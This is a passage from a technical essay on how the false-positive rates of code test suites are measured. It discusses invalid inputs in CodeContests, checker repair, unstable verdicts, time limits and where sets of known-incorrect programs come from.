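Many of the invalid inputs in CodeContests come from mutation. *Klear-CodeTest* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the dataset's makers took existing inputs and flipped bits, raised or lowered integers, and swapped or changed characters. Suppose an input for the closest-to-zero task starts with a 5, followed by five integers. If mutation turns the 5 into a 6, the list is one integer short. A C++ reference program may treat the missing integer as zero and print some pair, which becomes the expected output, while a correct Python program crashes and fails the test.

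People make these mistakes too. Wang and colleagues mention that a problem from the 2007 world finals of the ICPC, the main university programming contest, had a faulty test.

### How rejecting almost everything can look like success

For CodeContests+, Wang and colleagues had one language model write programs that generate inputs and another write the validators. When a validator rejected an input, the first model received the error message and revised its generator. The validators accepted only 67.1% of the 1.18 million generated tests in the original CodeContests.

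That figure depends on the validators, which aren't perfect. Wang and colleagues print one as a demonstration, for a map-colouring problem in which no two countries may overlap. It checks whether a corner of one country lies strictly inside another and whether any borders cross. Neither happens when the same country appears twice, so the validator accepts a map on which two countries overlap completely. Still, Shi and colleagues obtained a similar result with their own repaired validators. In a sample of 2,000 problems, they found 71.4% of the CodeContests tests valid and 99.7% of those in CodeContests+.

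Wang and colleagues next measured how well the tests separate correct programs from incorrect ones. For each problem, they drew up to 100 programs labeled "correct" and 100 labeled "incorrect", and kept the 10,166 problems with at least ten of each. This gave them 1.72 million programs. On more than 4,000 of the problems, the old tests rejected at least 90% of the incorrect programs (a TNR of at least 0.9) but also at least 90% of the correct ones (a TPR of at most 0.1). Wang and colleagues attribute this mainly to invalid inputs and the lack of checkers.

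These suites would look excellent to someone who ran them only on known-incorrect programs. For example, suppose a suite's valid tests accept every correct program and 40% of the incorrect ones. It also contains one invalid test that 90% of programs fail, whether or not they are correct.

| | Correct programs that pass (τ) | Incorrect programs that pass (φ) | TNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid tests only | 100% | 40% | 60% |
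| With the invalid test | 10% | 4% | 96% |

The invalid test has cut the false-positive rate to a tenth without detecting any faults. In the extreme case, a judge that rejects every program has a false-positive rate of zero. The only way to notice the problem is to run the suite on correct programs too.

A pass is also no stronger evidence of correctness than before. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula for w, the share of passing programs that are wrong, by τ shows that w depends on φ and τ only through their ratio φ/τ. That ratio is 0.4 in both rows of the table, so w is the same in both for any given proportion of correct programs in the group. The ratio is a useful safeguard because failures that affect correct and incorrect programs equally leave it unchanged.

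The largest version of Wang and colleagues' new tests, with about 98 tests per problem, nearly doubled the number of problems with both a TPR and a TNR of at least 0.9. Even the smallest version, with 25 tests per problem instead of the original 101, raised that number by more than 80%. More tests can't explain that gain, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of valid, better-chosen inputs from that of the new checkers.

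### How CodeHacker attacks its own tools

Before CodeHacker searches for faults in other programs, it attacks its own validator and checker. A language model reads the validator's code and proposes an invalid input that the validator might accept and an unusual valid input that it might reject. If either attack succeeds, the model rewrites the validator and tries again. The process ends after both attacks fail for a fixed number of rounds in a row. The model attacks the checker in the same way, using a wrong output that looks right and a right output that differs from the reference's.

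These attacks also need an oracle. If the model labels a wrong output as correct, the "repair" makes the checker accept outputs it should reject. CodeHacker therefore attacks the checker only with small inputs and requires the model to derive the correct output step by step. A second model audits the derivation. People also reviewed every repaired validator and checker in the resulting benchmark, which is a stronger safeguard than agreement between two models.

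CodeHacker then looks for counterexamples to incorrect programs that the CodeContests+ tests accept. A counterexample counts only if the validator accepts the input, the reference solution handles it and the program under attack fails on it. The best model found counterexamples for 65% of the programs. The official tests had rejected every one of these programs, so an experimenter who admitted only those with a counterexample from CodeHacker would leave out about a third.

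Shi and colleagues measured the effect of each step on 1,000 problems with several valid outputs.

| Tests and tools | TNR | TPR | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests+ | 82.18% | 95.34% | 17.82% |
| with repaired validators | 82.08% | 95.50% | 17.92% |
| and repaired checkers | 84.04% | 96.62% | 15.96% |
| and CodeHacker's counterexamples | 96.05% | 96.38% | 3.95% |

The false-positive rate rose slightly when the repaired validators removed invalid inputs, because about one incorrect program in a thousand had failed only on those inputs and had been counted as caught. Shi and colleagues call this a masking effect. In the closest-to-zero task, for example, an incorrect Python program that picks the two smallest absolute values might pass every valid test in a weak suite and crash only on the list that is one integer short. A correct Python program would also crash on that list, so the crash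 is unrelated to the fault. Once the list is removed, the incorrect program passes, which shows that the suite is too weak to catch the fault.

The effect is small here because nearly all the CodeContests+ tests were already valid. It was probably much larger in the original CodeContests. When Shi and colleagues removed the invalid inputs from that dataset, the remaining tests accepted 99% of the correct programs on 1,000 problems with a single right output, but rejected only 76% of the incorrect ones. Wang and colleagues had found a TNR of at least 90% on thousands of problems with the invalid inputs included. The two samples differ, so the size of the effect remains unknown.

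The repaired checkers raised both the TPR and the TNR, which indicates that the old checkers had rejected some correct programs and accepted some incorrect ones. Making a checker stricter can raise only the TNR, and making it looser can raise only the TPR.

The counterexamples brought by far the largest improvement, but the 3.95% probably makes them look more effective than they are. CodeHacker generated them to make incorrect programs from the same dataset fail, and Shi and colleagues don't mention holding any programs back for the final measurement.

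### Is a lower true positive rate a correction?

Adding the counterexamples lowered the TPR from 96.62% to 96.38%. Shi and colleagues argue that this is a correction, because the new tests expose faults in programs that the official judge had wrongly accepted. They also contrast their results with CodeContests' TPR of about 99% on single-answer problems, which they consider inflated. However, their counterexamples account for little of that gap. The TPR on single-answer problems was already 96.02% with the CodeContests+ tests, and the counterexamples lowered it only to 95.86%.

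Their claim may well be true, since official judges do accept some incorrect programs. Wang and colleagues found one that passes all the official tests but prints 2 on a new input whose correct answer is 3. But we can't tell from the TPR alone how often this happens. Shi and colleagues calculate it from the original labels, so a lower value shows only that more programs labelled "correct" now fail. Either the labels or the new tests could be wrong. A low TPR is not in itself evidence of better tests, because the old CodeContests suites that rejected nearly every correct program also had a low TPR.

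Competitive programmers also inspected 600 of the counterexamples and found all of them valid. This makes it less likely that faulty inputs caused the drop, but doesn't rule it out. If 0.5% of the counterexamples were faulty, a sample of 600 would include no faulty ones about one time in twenty. The inspected counterexamples also concerned programs that the official judge had already rejected, whereas the claim is about programs it had accepted.

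To settle the question, someone would have to take each accepted program that now fails, confirm that the input obeys the constraints, find the right answer without relying on the same reference, and check that the program's output is wrong. Failures caused by the time limit would need separate treatment, because a correct program may run more slowly on a different machine. If the sample had 100 correct programs per problem, as in Wang and colleagues' measurement, a drop of 0.24 percentage points would correspond to about 240 programs, which is a manageable number to check. The share of these with a confirmed counterexample would show how much of the drop comes from programs that had been wrongly accepted.

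### Repairing checkers or leaving the problems out

Fu and colleagues tested a simpler way of improving checkers. They prompted a language model to write a checker, then prompted it again to review the code and correct any errors. They tried this on 700 problems that need a checker and counted a checker as valid if it passed more than 95 of 100 tests. The review raised the number of valid checkers from 334 (48% of the problems) to 426 (61%), a relative gain of 27.5%. The other 274 problems still had no valid checker.

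Fu and colleagues add that the corrections mostly made the checkers stricter about invalid outputs and more reasonable about rounding. The pass rate can reflect the added strictness only if the 100 tests included wrong outputs, and they don't mention any deliberately wrong ones. If all the outputs were right, a checker that accepts everything would score 100%.

They also kept an input only if two trusted solutions printed identical outputs. In the closest-to-zero task, two solutions that break ties differently would disagree on nearly every long random list. Without a checker that accepts both answers, this rule would discard the long lists that expose slow programs. If the two solutions broke ties the same way, the inputs would stay, but a text comparison would reject correct programs that chose another pair.

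Yang and colleagues avoided the difficulty by leaving out every problem that needs a checker. They also required ten correct programs to print identical outputs on the same inputs. The second rule can remove problems that the first leaves in, but only if the inputs contain ties. On short random lists, ten correct programs for the closest-to-zero task would almost certainly print the same outputs.

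Excluding problems with many valid outputs keeps bad checkers from corrupting the labels, but the measured rate then applies only to problems with a single valid output. Shi and colleagues' tests of four collections of contest problems, including HardTests and TACO, give some idea of how much this matters. They first removed invalid inputs, and they used their repaired checkers where needed.

| Tests | φ with one right output | φ with several right outputs |
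|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 23.7% | 22.3% |
| HardTests | 20.8% | 24.6% |
| TACO | 16.3% | 14.5% |
| CodeContests+ | 14.3% | 16.0% |

The difference goes in both directions. If a quarter of the incorrect programs came from problems with several right outputs, excluding them would change the overall rate by at most about one percentage point.

The repaired checkers partly account for this small difference. With its original checkers, CodeContests+ had a false-positive rate of 17.9% on problems with several valid outputs, 3.6 points above its rate on the others. Repairing the checkers removed more than half of that gap. An experiment that excludes these problems misses the false positives that loose checkers cause, so its rate is likely too low for a suite that uses such checkers.

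## Programs and verdicts that change from run to run

Some programs fail a test on one run and pass it on the next, but every measurement described so far assumes that a program that fails a test would fail it again. For example, a Python program for topological ordering might keep the names of the items it could print next in a set and repeatedly take one out. Python hashes text with a new random seed each time it starts, so the names can come out in a different order on each run. Every order the program prints is valid, but a judge that compares text accepts only the runs whose output matches the reference.

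### Variation in the program, the test and the machine

Uninitialised memory, like hash order, can make the program itself vary from run to run. Suppose a C++ program for the closest-to-zero task never gives its best sum a starting value. The variable then holds whatever an earlier computation left in that memory. The program works if this is a large number, but if it is zero, no sum is closer to zero and the program prints "0 0".

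In a *race*, two parts of a program run at the same time and the result depends on their timing. For example, two threads might search different pairs and share one stored best sum, currently 10. One finds a sum of 3 and the other a sum of 7. Both read the 10 before either writes, so each stores its own sum as an improvement. If the thread with the 7 writes last, it overwrites the 3.

A test can vary from run to run even if the program doesn't. The faulty program that starts its best sum at one billion is deterministic, but it fails on about a quarter of random lists of two integers. If a test draws a new list on each run instead of fixing the random seed, it will fail about one run in four. Developers call a test *flaky* if it can pass and fail on the same code. *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?* (2026) describes a test that relied on the order of the entries in some JSON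 text, which nothing guarantees, and another that was flaky because a helper function changed a shared variable. Human reviewers thought they could spot the first kind of problem by reading the test, but not the second, because the helper's code was elsewhere. Tests that download packages also depend on the network and on which versions are available that day.

*The machine* matters too. A `long` in C++ has 32 bits on Windows but 64 bits on most Linux systems. A program that stores squared sums in a `long` gives the right answer for 1, 2, 50,000 on Linux, but on Windows the square of 1 + 50,000 overflows. Each machine gives the same verdict on every run, but the two machines' verdicts differ. A numerical library may also add numbers in a different order on different machines and change the last digits, though a checker's tolerance usually allows for this. The machine's speed matters whenever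 there is a time limit.

### A failure probability in place of a label

Let q be the probability that a program fails a suite on one run. It depends on the program, the suite and the machine. For example, if a program fails each of 100 tests independently with probability 0.1%, then q = 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

If runs are independent, the program passes k of them in a row with probability (1 − q)ᵏ. An experimenter who labels it incorrect after any failure in k runs therefore does so with probability

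1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

The label doesn't change the program, which still passes a later run with probability 1 − q.

| q | Labelled incorrect after 1 run | after 10 runs | after 30 runs | Passes a later run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 99.9% | almost 100% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 65% | 96% | 90% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 10% | 26% | 99% |

A program that fails each run with probability q = 0.1 usually passes a single run. If it fails, it enters the known-incorrect set, but it still passes the next run 90% of the time and then counts as a false positive.

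Suppose an experimenter has 900 programs that always fail and 1,000 unstable ones with q = 0.1, and uses the same tests for labelling and for the measurement. If all the programs were stable, the measured rate would be zero, but here it depends on how the experimenter assigns the labels.

| A program is incorrect if it | Unstable programs labelled incorrect | Size of the set | Pass the next run | Measured rate |
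|---|---|---|---|---|
| fails a single run | 100 | 1,000 | 90 | 9% |
| fails at least one run in ten | 651 | 1,551 | 586 | 38% |
| fails two runs out of two | 10 | 910 | 9 | 1% |

Extra runs can thus raise or lower the measured rate. Requiring two failures lowers it by excluding most unstable programs, but the ten it still includes pass the next run 90% of the time. If all the unstable programs are truly incorrect, φ for a single run is 900/1,900, or 47%, and the ten-run rule comes closest to it. If none of them are, φ is zero, and the two-failure rule comes closest.

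The formulas also assume that runs are independent. If a program fails only when the server is busy, ten runs within a minute when the server is quiet provide little more evidence than one run.

### Is an unstable program incorrect?

Some programs are random by design. The Miller–Rabin test, a standard method for deciding whether a large number is prime, runs in rounds, each using a randomly picked number to look for evidence that the large number isn't prime. If the large number isn't prime, a round fails to find evidence at most a quarter of the time, so 15 rounds all fail at most once in 4¹⁵ ≈ 1.07 billion runs. By comparison, the program with two threads might print a wrong pair once in ten runs.

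If a program is incorrect whenever it could print a wrong output, both of these programs are incorrect, and so are standard methods that hardly anyone would reject. Both programs would be correct if they only had to be right on most runs. A sensible definition sets a threshold somewhere between them, but a number such as "one in a million" does not fully specify the definition.

The threshold for the probability of failure should apply to the worst permitted input, not to an average over inputs, with only the program's own random choices left to chance. Programs that compare long texts, for example, often use a *rolling hash*, which turns each text into a number and compares the numbers. With about a billion possible numbers, two different random texts get the same number about once in a billion comparisons. But if the hash's parameters are fixed in the code, an attacker can calculate two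 different texts that get the same number and make the program fail every time. Shi and colleagues built a generator for such inputs into CodeHacker. It applied to only about 0.4% of submissions but broke every one it was used on. If the program instead draws its parameters at random when it starts, an attacker can't prepare such an input in advance, and even the worst input almost never makes the program fail. An average over random inputs would miss this difference, because both versions fail equally rarely on those.

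Whoever sets the threshold must also say whether it applies to one test or a whole suite, and on what machine. The Miller–Rabin bound holds on any machine with a good source of random numbers. The race has no such bound. It may fail in one run in ten on one server and in one run in two on a server with more processors. The lack of a bound is a better reason to call the race incorrect than a failure rate of one in ten.

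Finally, someone has to decide how much evidence is enough. After n runs without a failure, one can be 95% confident only that the failure rate q is below about 3/n. About 30 such runs are enough to rule out a rate of one in ten, but ruling out one in a billion takes three billion runs, or 35 days at a millisecond each. A threshold that low therefore relies on a mathematical proof.

### Time and memory limits

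In practice, time and memory limits are the largest source of unstable verdicts. Suppose a program takes 1.95 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05 seconds, and the limit is 2 seconds. If its running times are normally distributed, it exceeds the limit in about 16% of runs. It would fail nearly every run on a machine 10% slower and almost none on a machine 10% faster.

Most slow programs exceed the time limit by a wide margin. For a list of 200,000 integers, a program that tries every pair must check about 20 billion pairs, which takes around 20 seconds at a billion per second. A program that sorts the list first needs only a few million steps. A two-second limit separates the two methods on any ordinary machine. Verdicts change from run to run only for programs whose running time is close to the limit.

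If the task statement sets the time limit, the slow program is incorrect, because it violates the statement just as it would by printing the wrong positions. But a limit in seconds means little unless the machine is specified, and an answer that arrives after 20 seconds is still right. Someone who wants to know whether a model understood the problem may reasonably count the program as a success. Evaluators have to state which choice they made because it can change the result more than tenfold, as the history of one widely cited figure shows.

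### The 46% figure for CodeContests

*HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the HardTests collection, reports that 46% of the programs that pass the CodeContests tests are "semantically correct, but too inefficient to pass human-written tests". A poster for the same work, *HardTestGen* (2026), shortens this to "46% that pass are too slow".

Their source is *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), which introduced CodeContests. The AlphaCode researchers examined by hand one passing program for each of 50 problems that one of their models had solved, and did the same for APPS, an older collection.

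| Tests | Passing programs that are wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|
| APPS | 60% | 70% |
| CodeContests before extra tests | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests as published | 4% | 46% |

Of the programs that pass the CodeContests tests, 46% are wrong or too slow. About 42% (21 of the 50 sampled) are right but too slow, though with a sample this small the true share could be anywhere from about 29% to 56%. People judged the slowness by examining the code, not by running human-written tests. He and colleagues also state that 60% of programs passing the APPS tests are wrong. That figure comes from the first column of results, where the corresponding figure for CodeContests is 4%.

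All these figures are w, the share of passing programs that are wrong, not φ. They come from a small model that made up to a million attempts per CodeContests problem, which gave flawed programs many chances to pass. The figure for a current model making a few attempts could be very different.

Still, the tests clearly miss many slow programs. Codeforces doesn't display tests longer than about 400 characters, while a list of 200,000 large integers takes up about two million. The dataset therefore lacks the longest inputs, and small mutations of short inputs don't produce long ones. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained on CodeContests with models trained on CodeContests+, which has fewer tests but a much wider range of input sizes. On hard problems, 28.9% of the programs from the CodeContests models exceeded a time or memory limit, compared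 with 15.8% from the CodeContests+ models.

A large input doesn't always expose a slow program. In an example from He and colleagues, a program must add up the distances from every node of a tree to its root, and a slow solution walks the whole path from each node. A random tree with 200,000 nodes is only a few dozen levels deep, so this takes a few million steps. If the tree is a single chain with the same number of nodes, it takes about 20 billion. Language models seem to have trouble finding such inputs. Yang and colleagues compared tests generated by 15 models, and every model's tests exposed a smaller share of the programs that exceed the time limit than of those that print wrong answers (20.9% and 42.0% for GPT-4.1).

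### Faults hidden behind a timeout

A program that runs out of time may also produce wrong output. A judge reports the first failure it finds, so "time limit exceeded" doesn't show what the program would have printed. Zheng and colleagues reran programs that had exceeded a limit and gave them 100 times as long. The counts below correspond to the published percentages for the models they had trained on the full set of tests.

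| Result with 100 times the time | Programs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passes every test | 87 | 33% |
| Prints a wrong answer | 17 | 6% |
| Runs out of memory | 27 | 10% |
| Still too slow | 124 | 47% |
| Fails in another way | 7 | 3% |

Across all the trained models, including those rewarded for passing only small tests, 16 to 40% of the programs passed every test with the extra time, and 5 to 14% ran out of memory.

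Running the slow programs longer can't settle every case, because a correct program that takes exponential time may never finish. For each program that had neither passed nor printed a wrong answer, Zheng and colleagues therefore asked Claude 4.5 Sonnet several times whether the program had a logical fault. They took the majority answer and reviewed disagreements by hand. They classified 5 to 32% of the original limit failures as wrong for reasons other than speed. For the 262 programs in the table, the share was 24%, or 63 programs. Only 17 of those 63 had printed a wrong answer, so the verdicts on the other 46 rest mainly on a language model's answers.

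If an experimenter ignores speed, keeping all timeouts in the known-incorrect set includes many correct programs, but removing them all also removes some incorrect ones. Deng and colleagues assembled a training set from judged programs, in which 31% of the rejected programs had exceeded a time or memory limit. They chose that mix, so the figure is only a rough guide to how common such programs are. If a third of the programs that exceeded a limit were correct but slow, ε for an experimenter who ignores speed would be about 10%.

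### How often verdicts change

Measuring q requires running the same program repeatedly. *Systematic Detection of Energy Regressions in Software Version Histories* (2026) did this as a by-product of measuring energy use in 2,162 versions of Java projects. Instability was rare in these projects, but where it occurred it was large enough to make a single verdict unreliable. Seven versions (0.32%) sometimes failed their own test suites. One failed 5 runs out of 30, so a single run would have labelled it incorrect one time in six. Three others failed 17 times in all, which is 0.03% of the study's 64,860 runs. But the study averaged 30 runs per version, so if those three also ran 30 times each, they failed about 19% of their own runs.

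Benchmark scores vary more, partly because each run produces new programs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that a model's score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. Because the programs differed between runs, this doesn't show whether the same program would get the same verdict twice.

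The machine can affect results just as much. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a 6-point gap in scores between the most and least generous computing resources on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where a model works through a command line. Raising the resource ceiling to three times each task's specification cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1%. These results again combine effects on the model's work with effects on the tests, because both run on the same machine.

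*Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) describes a cleaner design, which reruns unchanged patches that already have a verdict, so the model can't cause any change in the verdict. It lists network access, computing resources and the choice of package versions as known causes of unstable results. Several projects now store the packages in advance and grade without a network, which removes one source of variation but can introduce a new error. If they store only the packages that the gold patch needs, a correct patch that uses a different package fails every time.

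### Rejudging and reproducing the official setup

For contest programs, experimenters can copy the official judge's setup. Shi and colleagues reproduced the Windows compiler environment that Codeforces uses, which avoids differences such as the size of a `long`. Deng and colleagues compiled programs with the same settings as the original contests and ran them all on one server. They reran the 1,525 faulty programs in UOJ-Bench, an existing benchmark, and reproduced the published outcomes. This suggests that verdicts on contest programs are mostly stable when the setup matches the original.

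Deng and colleagues rejudged every program for their own benchmark and kept only those that received the same score as before. They judged accepted programs several times to catch changes caused by varying running times. The extra runs make sense especially for accepted programs. A program with q = 0.1 fails twice in a row only 1% of the time, so a second run keeps nearly all such programs out of the known-incorrect set. But it passes five times in a row 59% of the time, so it could easily end up among the correct ones.

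Dropping unstable cases makes the labels repeatable but biases the selection. It can remove real faults such as races and uninitialised memory, and the benchmark then can't be used to measure how often a test suite misses them. Dropping whole tasks can have a similar effect. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI evaluated o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks because of infrastructure problems. If the 23 missing tasks had the least stable tests, verdicts on the remaining tasks would be more stable than verdicts on the full benchmark.

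## Where sets of known-incorrect programs come from

Experimenters usually fill a known-incorrect set with submissions that an online judge rejected, or with accepted submissions for which another contestant later found a failing input. They also insert faults into correct programs, prompt a language model for wrong code, or have people judge patches. The choice of source affects which correct programs are wrongly included in the set and which incorrect ones are left out.

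### Submissions that an online judge rejected

Rejected contest submissions are a popular source of known-incorrect programs because contest sites have already labelled millions of submissions. Each label depends on the judge's tests, reference solution, checker, and time and memory limits. A fault in any of these can put correct programs into the set, and so can a task statement with two reasonable readings.

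Rejected programs that don't compile are useless for comparing test suites, because every suite rejects them. They made up 5% of the 17,000 rejected programs in the training set that Deng and colleagues assembled. Including them lowers the measured share of incorrect programs that pass a suite. If 14 of 200 incorrect programs pass, the rate is 7%, but adding 50 programs that don't compile reduces it to 5.6%.

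Programs that fail only one or two tests have the opposite effect. For their benchmark USACO-Judge, Deng and colleagues collected 900 programs, written by five language models and five human programmers, for 39 problems from the 2026 contests of the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO). Each of the 21 harder problems has 10 accepted programs and 20 rejected ones, with the rejected programs spread evenly over five score bands from 1–19 to 80–99 points out of 100. A test suite that passes 30% of the rejected programs in the top band and 2% of those in each of the other bands would have a false-positive rate of 7.6% on this mix. In the training set, 47% of the rejected programs scored 76 or more, so the same suite's rate there would be about 15%. Deng and colleagues set the proportions in both mixes, so neither reflects what contestants naturally submit.

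This source leaves out the incorrect programs that the judge accepted. In *Who Judges the Judge*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2023) looked for such programs among 541,552 accepted solutions to 939 problems. The solutions came from the contest site AtCoder, and the study ran them on additional, randomly generated tests, according to Hort and Moonen (2025) in *Codehacks*. These tests revealed 3,440 bugs, and 43.4% of the problems had at least one accepted solution that was wrong.

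If each bug belongs to a different solution, only about one accepted solution in 157 was wrong. Many problems are affected partly because each has 577 accepted solutions on average. But if the wrong solutions had been spread randomly across the problems, about 97% of the problems would have had at least one. The wrong solutions must therefore be concentrated on certain problems, perhaps those with weak tests. Both figures are probably too low, because random tests miss some faults.

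One in 157 is the wrong share w, not the false-positive rate φ. A known-incorrect set may lose only a few programs this way, but those programs have already passed one test suite and are more likely than others to pass the next. Code coverage didn't expose the problem. The judge's tests had run every line of the program for 88.2% of the wrong solutions and every branch for 78.9%.

Deng and colleagues also found wrong programs among accepted ones. They trained a language model called Arbiter to judge whether a contest program is correct and, if it finds a likely fault, to write an input that makes the program fail. A validator checks that the input is legal, and the judge then compares the program with a reference solution on that input. Arbiter's inputs broke programs that the official USACO tests had accepted, and the paper presents two cases. The evaluation counts such programs as incorrect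 despite the official verdict.

Two cases prove that official acceptance can be wrong, but they don't show how often it is. Running Arbiter on every accepted program wouldn't show that either. It found counterexamples for 79% of the incorrect programs on the harder USACO problems, so it would probably miss many wrongly accepted programs too.

### Accepted submissions that another contestant broke

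Codeforces lets contestants attack, or *hack*, each other's accepted submissions during a contest. The attacker supplies an input, and the site checks that it obeys the problem's constraints. If the submission fails on the input, for example because its output differs from that of a solution chosen in advance, the attacker gains points. The attacker loses points if the attack fails.

Hort and Moonen collected records of 1,002,339 attempts, of which 393,382 (39%) succeeded. Another 15.4% used inputs that broke the problem's constraints, even though the attackers stood to lose points, so constraints are evidently easy to get wrong. Without a validator, some of those inputs would have made correct programs look faulty.

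A successful hack is a counterexample that anyone can run again, so few hacked programs should be correct. The exceptions would come from a faulty validator, reference solution or checker.

The source omits incorrect programs that nobody hacked. Hort and Moonen point out that the number of hacks depends on a problem's original tests. A problem with few tests may attract many easy hacks, and one with thorough tests may have none. Attackers also choose which programs to read.

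Researchers lose more programs when they turn the records into a dataset. The Codeforces interface shortens long inputs, so Hort and Moonen had to drop 104,765 successful hacks (27%), probably including many that exposed slow programs. The site also doesn't permit automatic copying of submissions, so they matched the hacks to an older collection from 2018, which gave them the code of only 2,196 broken programs.

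UOJ-Bench, the benchmark whose verdicts Deng and colleagues reproduced, takes its programs from another contest site, the Universal Online Judge. It contains 479 programs that scored at least 60 points but failed the site's standard tests, and 1,046 that passed those tests before a user found an input that made them fail. Deng and colleagues had twelve model setups search for counterexamples to the programs in both groups. The table shows how often four of the setups succeeded.

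| Model | Programs that failed the standard tests | Programs that passed and were then hacked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 77.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.0% | 67.1% |
| Arbiter | 61.5% | 50.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 29.1% | 20.1% |

All twelve models did worse on the hacked programs, which suggests that these programs have subtler faults. The gap would probably be larger if the other group included programs that scored below 60. But the two groups may cover different problems, and the best model did almost as well on the hacked programs as on the others.

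A set of hacked programs can't be used to rate the test suite they originally passed. All 1,046 passed the standard tests, so the false-positive rate of those tests on this set is 100%, however good they are. If the site then added every successful hack to its tests, the rate on the same programs would fall to zero. The same problem affects any set chosen because a suite disagreed with the official labels. Shi and colleagues built their benchmark from about 6,000 disagreements between the official labels and the CodeContests+ tests, so those tests accept every incorrect program that entered it this way.

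### Programs with inserted faults

When experimenters insert a fault into a correct program, they label the result incorrect because they assume the change made it so. The assumption fails for equivalent mutants, which behave the same as the original program, so many experimenters also require a failing test. *SynthFix* (2026), which describes a system for repairing code, does this with MBPP, a collection of short Python problems. It makes small changes, such as swapping an operator or shifting a boundary by one, and keeps a changed program only if the original passes all of the problem's tests and the changed program fails at least one.

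This rule removes equivalent mutants, but it also removes every fault that the tests miss. Suppose a tool produces 100 mutants of a program. Twenty are equivalent to the original, 60 are faulty and fail a test, and 20 are faulty but pass every test. The tests' actual false-positive rate on the faulty mutants is 20 out of 80, or 25%.

| Mutants in the known-incorrect set | Size of the set | Pass | Measured rate |
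|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Only the faulty ones | 80 | 20 | 25% |
| Only those that fail a test | 60 | 0 | 0% |

The rule in *SynthFix* suits its purpose of collecting faulty programs for a system to repair. Using the set to measure a test suite would require other tests to confirm the faults, and the set would still lack the faults that those tests miss.

Inserted faults may also differ from the mistakes that programmers make. For the closest-to-zero task, a mutation tool can easily make a loop stop one step early, but it is very unlikely to produce the program that picks the two smallest absolute values. That program is based on a wrong idea about the task and has little in common with a correct solution.

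*Who Judges the Judge* gives some evidence that the difference between inserted and real faults matters. For 32.5% of the wrong solutions that the judge had accepted, its tests had a perfect mutation score, meaning that they caught the faults a tool inserted into the program but missed the programmer's own. A test suite could therefore have a false-positive rate of zero on programs with inserted faults and still accept programs with real ones.

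Codeflaws, an older dataset, pairs rejected Codeforces submissions with accepted ones, so its faults are real rather than artificial. But the Codeforces judge decides both labels, so the incorrect set again omits wrong programs that the judge accepted.

### Deliberately wrong code from language models

A language model can write wrong programs on request, but some of them turn out to be right. At Meta, for example, many of the "faulty" mutants a model wrote differed from the original only by a comment. Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026), in *DELULU*, met the same problem when they built a benchmark of invented names in code. They took about 40,000 passages from public repositories, removed a piece of each, and asked Claude Sonnet to write a wrong replacement. The model was to change exactly one method, keyword argument, variable or import to a plausible name that did not exist.

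Erfanian and colleagues warn that some of the code labelled wrong at this stage may be valid. For example, many Python functions accept any keyword argument, so a call with an invented one may run without an error. Of the 374 Python examples in the finished benchmark, only 22 have an invented argument, while 166 have an invented import.

To remove such cases, Erfanian and colleagues ran both versions of each file in an isolated environment. They kept a pair only if the original ran without errors and the altered version produced the expected error, such as one for calling an unknown method. They tried this only on the roughly 5% of files that didn't depend on the rest of the same project. Around 40% of the pairs from these files met both conditions at first, and about 75% did after a model had repaired the environment, for example by installing a missing library. The remaining quarter can't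 be taken as the contamination ε, because it includes pairs whose original version wouldn't run.

Indirect evidence suggests that many of the unchecked labels were wrong. Erfanian and colleagues asked language models to judge the original and the altered version of each passage. On the unchecked pairs, GPT-5.2-Codex's judgements of both versions matched the labels for 56% of the imports and 65% of the keyword arguments. On the finished benchmark, the figures were 75% and 87%. The selection favoured pairs that this model or one of three others had misjudged, so the scores should have fallen. Wrong labels would explain the rise, because a model that correctly accepts valid code is marked wrong if that code is labelled incorrect. But the finished benchmark contains only self-contained files, which may also be easier to judge.

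Three human experts then reviewed the 1,957 pairs that had passed the checks. They rejected 6 and edited 207. This suggests that few bad pairs were left, although the experts could see each version's label, and people who know the expected answer tend to agree with it.

Erfanian and colleagues got reliable labels, but only for a very narrow selection of errors. They excluded logic errors and loops that run once too often, because no standard error message would confirm them. In Python, any test that reaches a call to an invented method catches the error, and in Java or Rust the program doesn't compile, so every suite rejects it. A suite that only checked whether programs run to the end would have a low false-positive rate on this set, but it would accept almost any program that prints a wrong answer.

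An experimenter could instead ask a model to write a complete solution with a subtle fault, and keep the program only if a counterexample is found. The set would then contain errors of logic, but only the kinds that the model produces and that the search for counterexamples can expose.

### Patches that people judged

Most of the evidence on human labels comes from automatic program repair. A repair tool changes a buggy program until it passes all the project's tests. A patch that passes the tests but is still wrong is called *overfitting*. Because correct and overfitting patches both pass the tests, researchers judge each patch by comparing it with the one that the project's developers wrote. The patches often come from the researchers' own tool.

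Le, Bao and colleagues (2018), in *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment*, checked such labels with 35 professional developers. For each of 189 patches from eight repair tools, five of them answered "yes", "no" or "I don't know" when asked whether the patch was equivalent in meaning to the project developers' patch.

All five developers gave the same definite answer for 118 patches (62.4%), and a majority agreed on 187. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, averaged 0.69 across pairs of developers. Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that can leave out the "don't know" answers, was 0.73. By the usual convention, this is substantial agreement.

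Some of the disagreement came from carelessness. Le and colleagues emailed 11 developers who had disagreed with the majority and asked them to look again, without telling them why. Eight replied, and five of them changed their answers to match the majority's. Of the other three, one was unsure about a complicated expression, one objected to a difference that others might ignore, and one thought the two patches had similar intentions.

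The researchers' own labels matched the majority for 89% of the patches, but the two labels were not equally reliable.

| Researchers' label | Majority says incorrect | Majority says correct |
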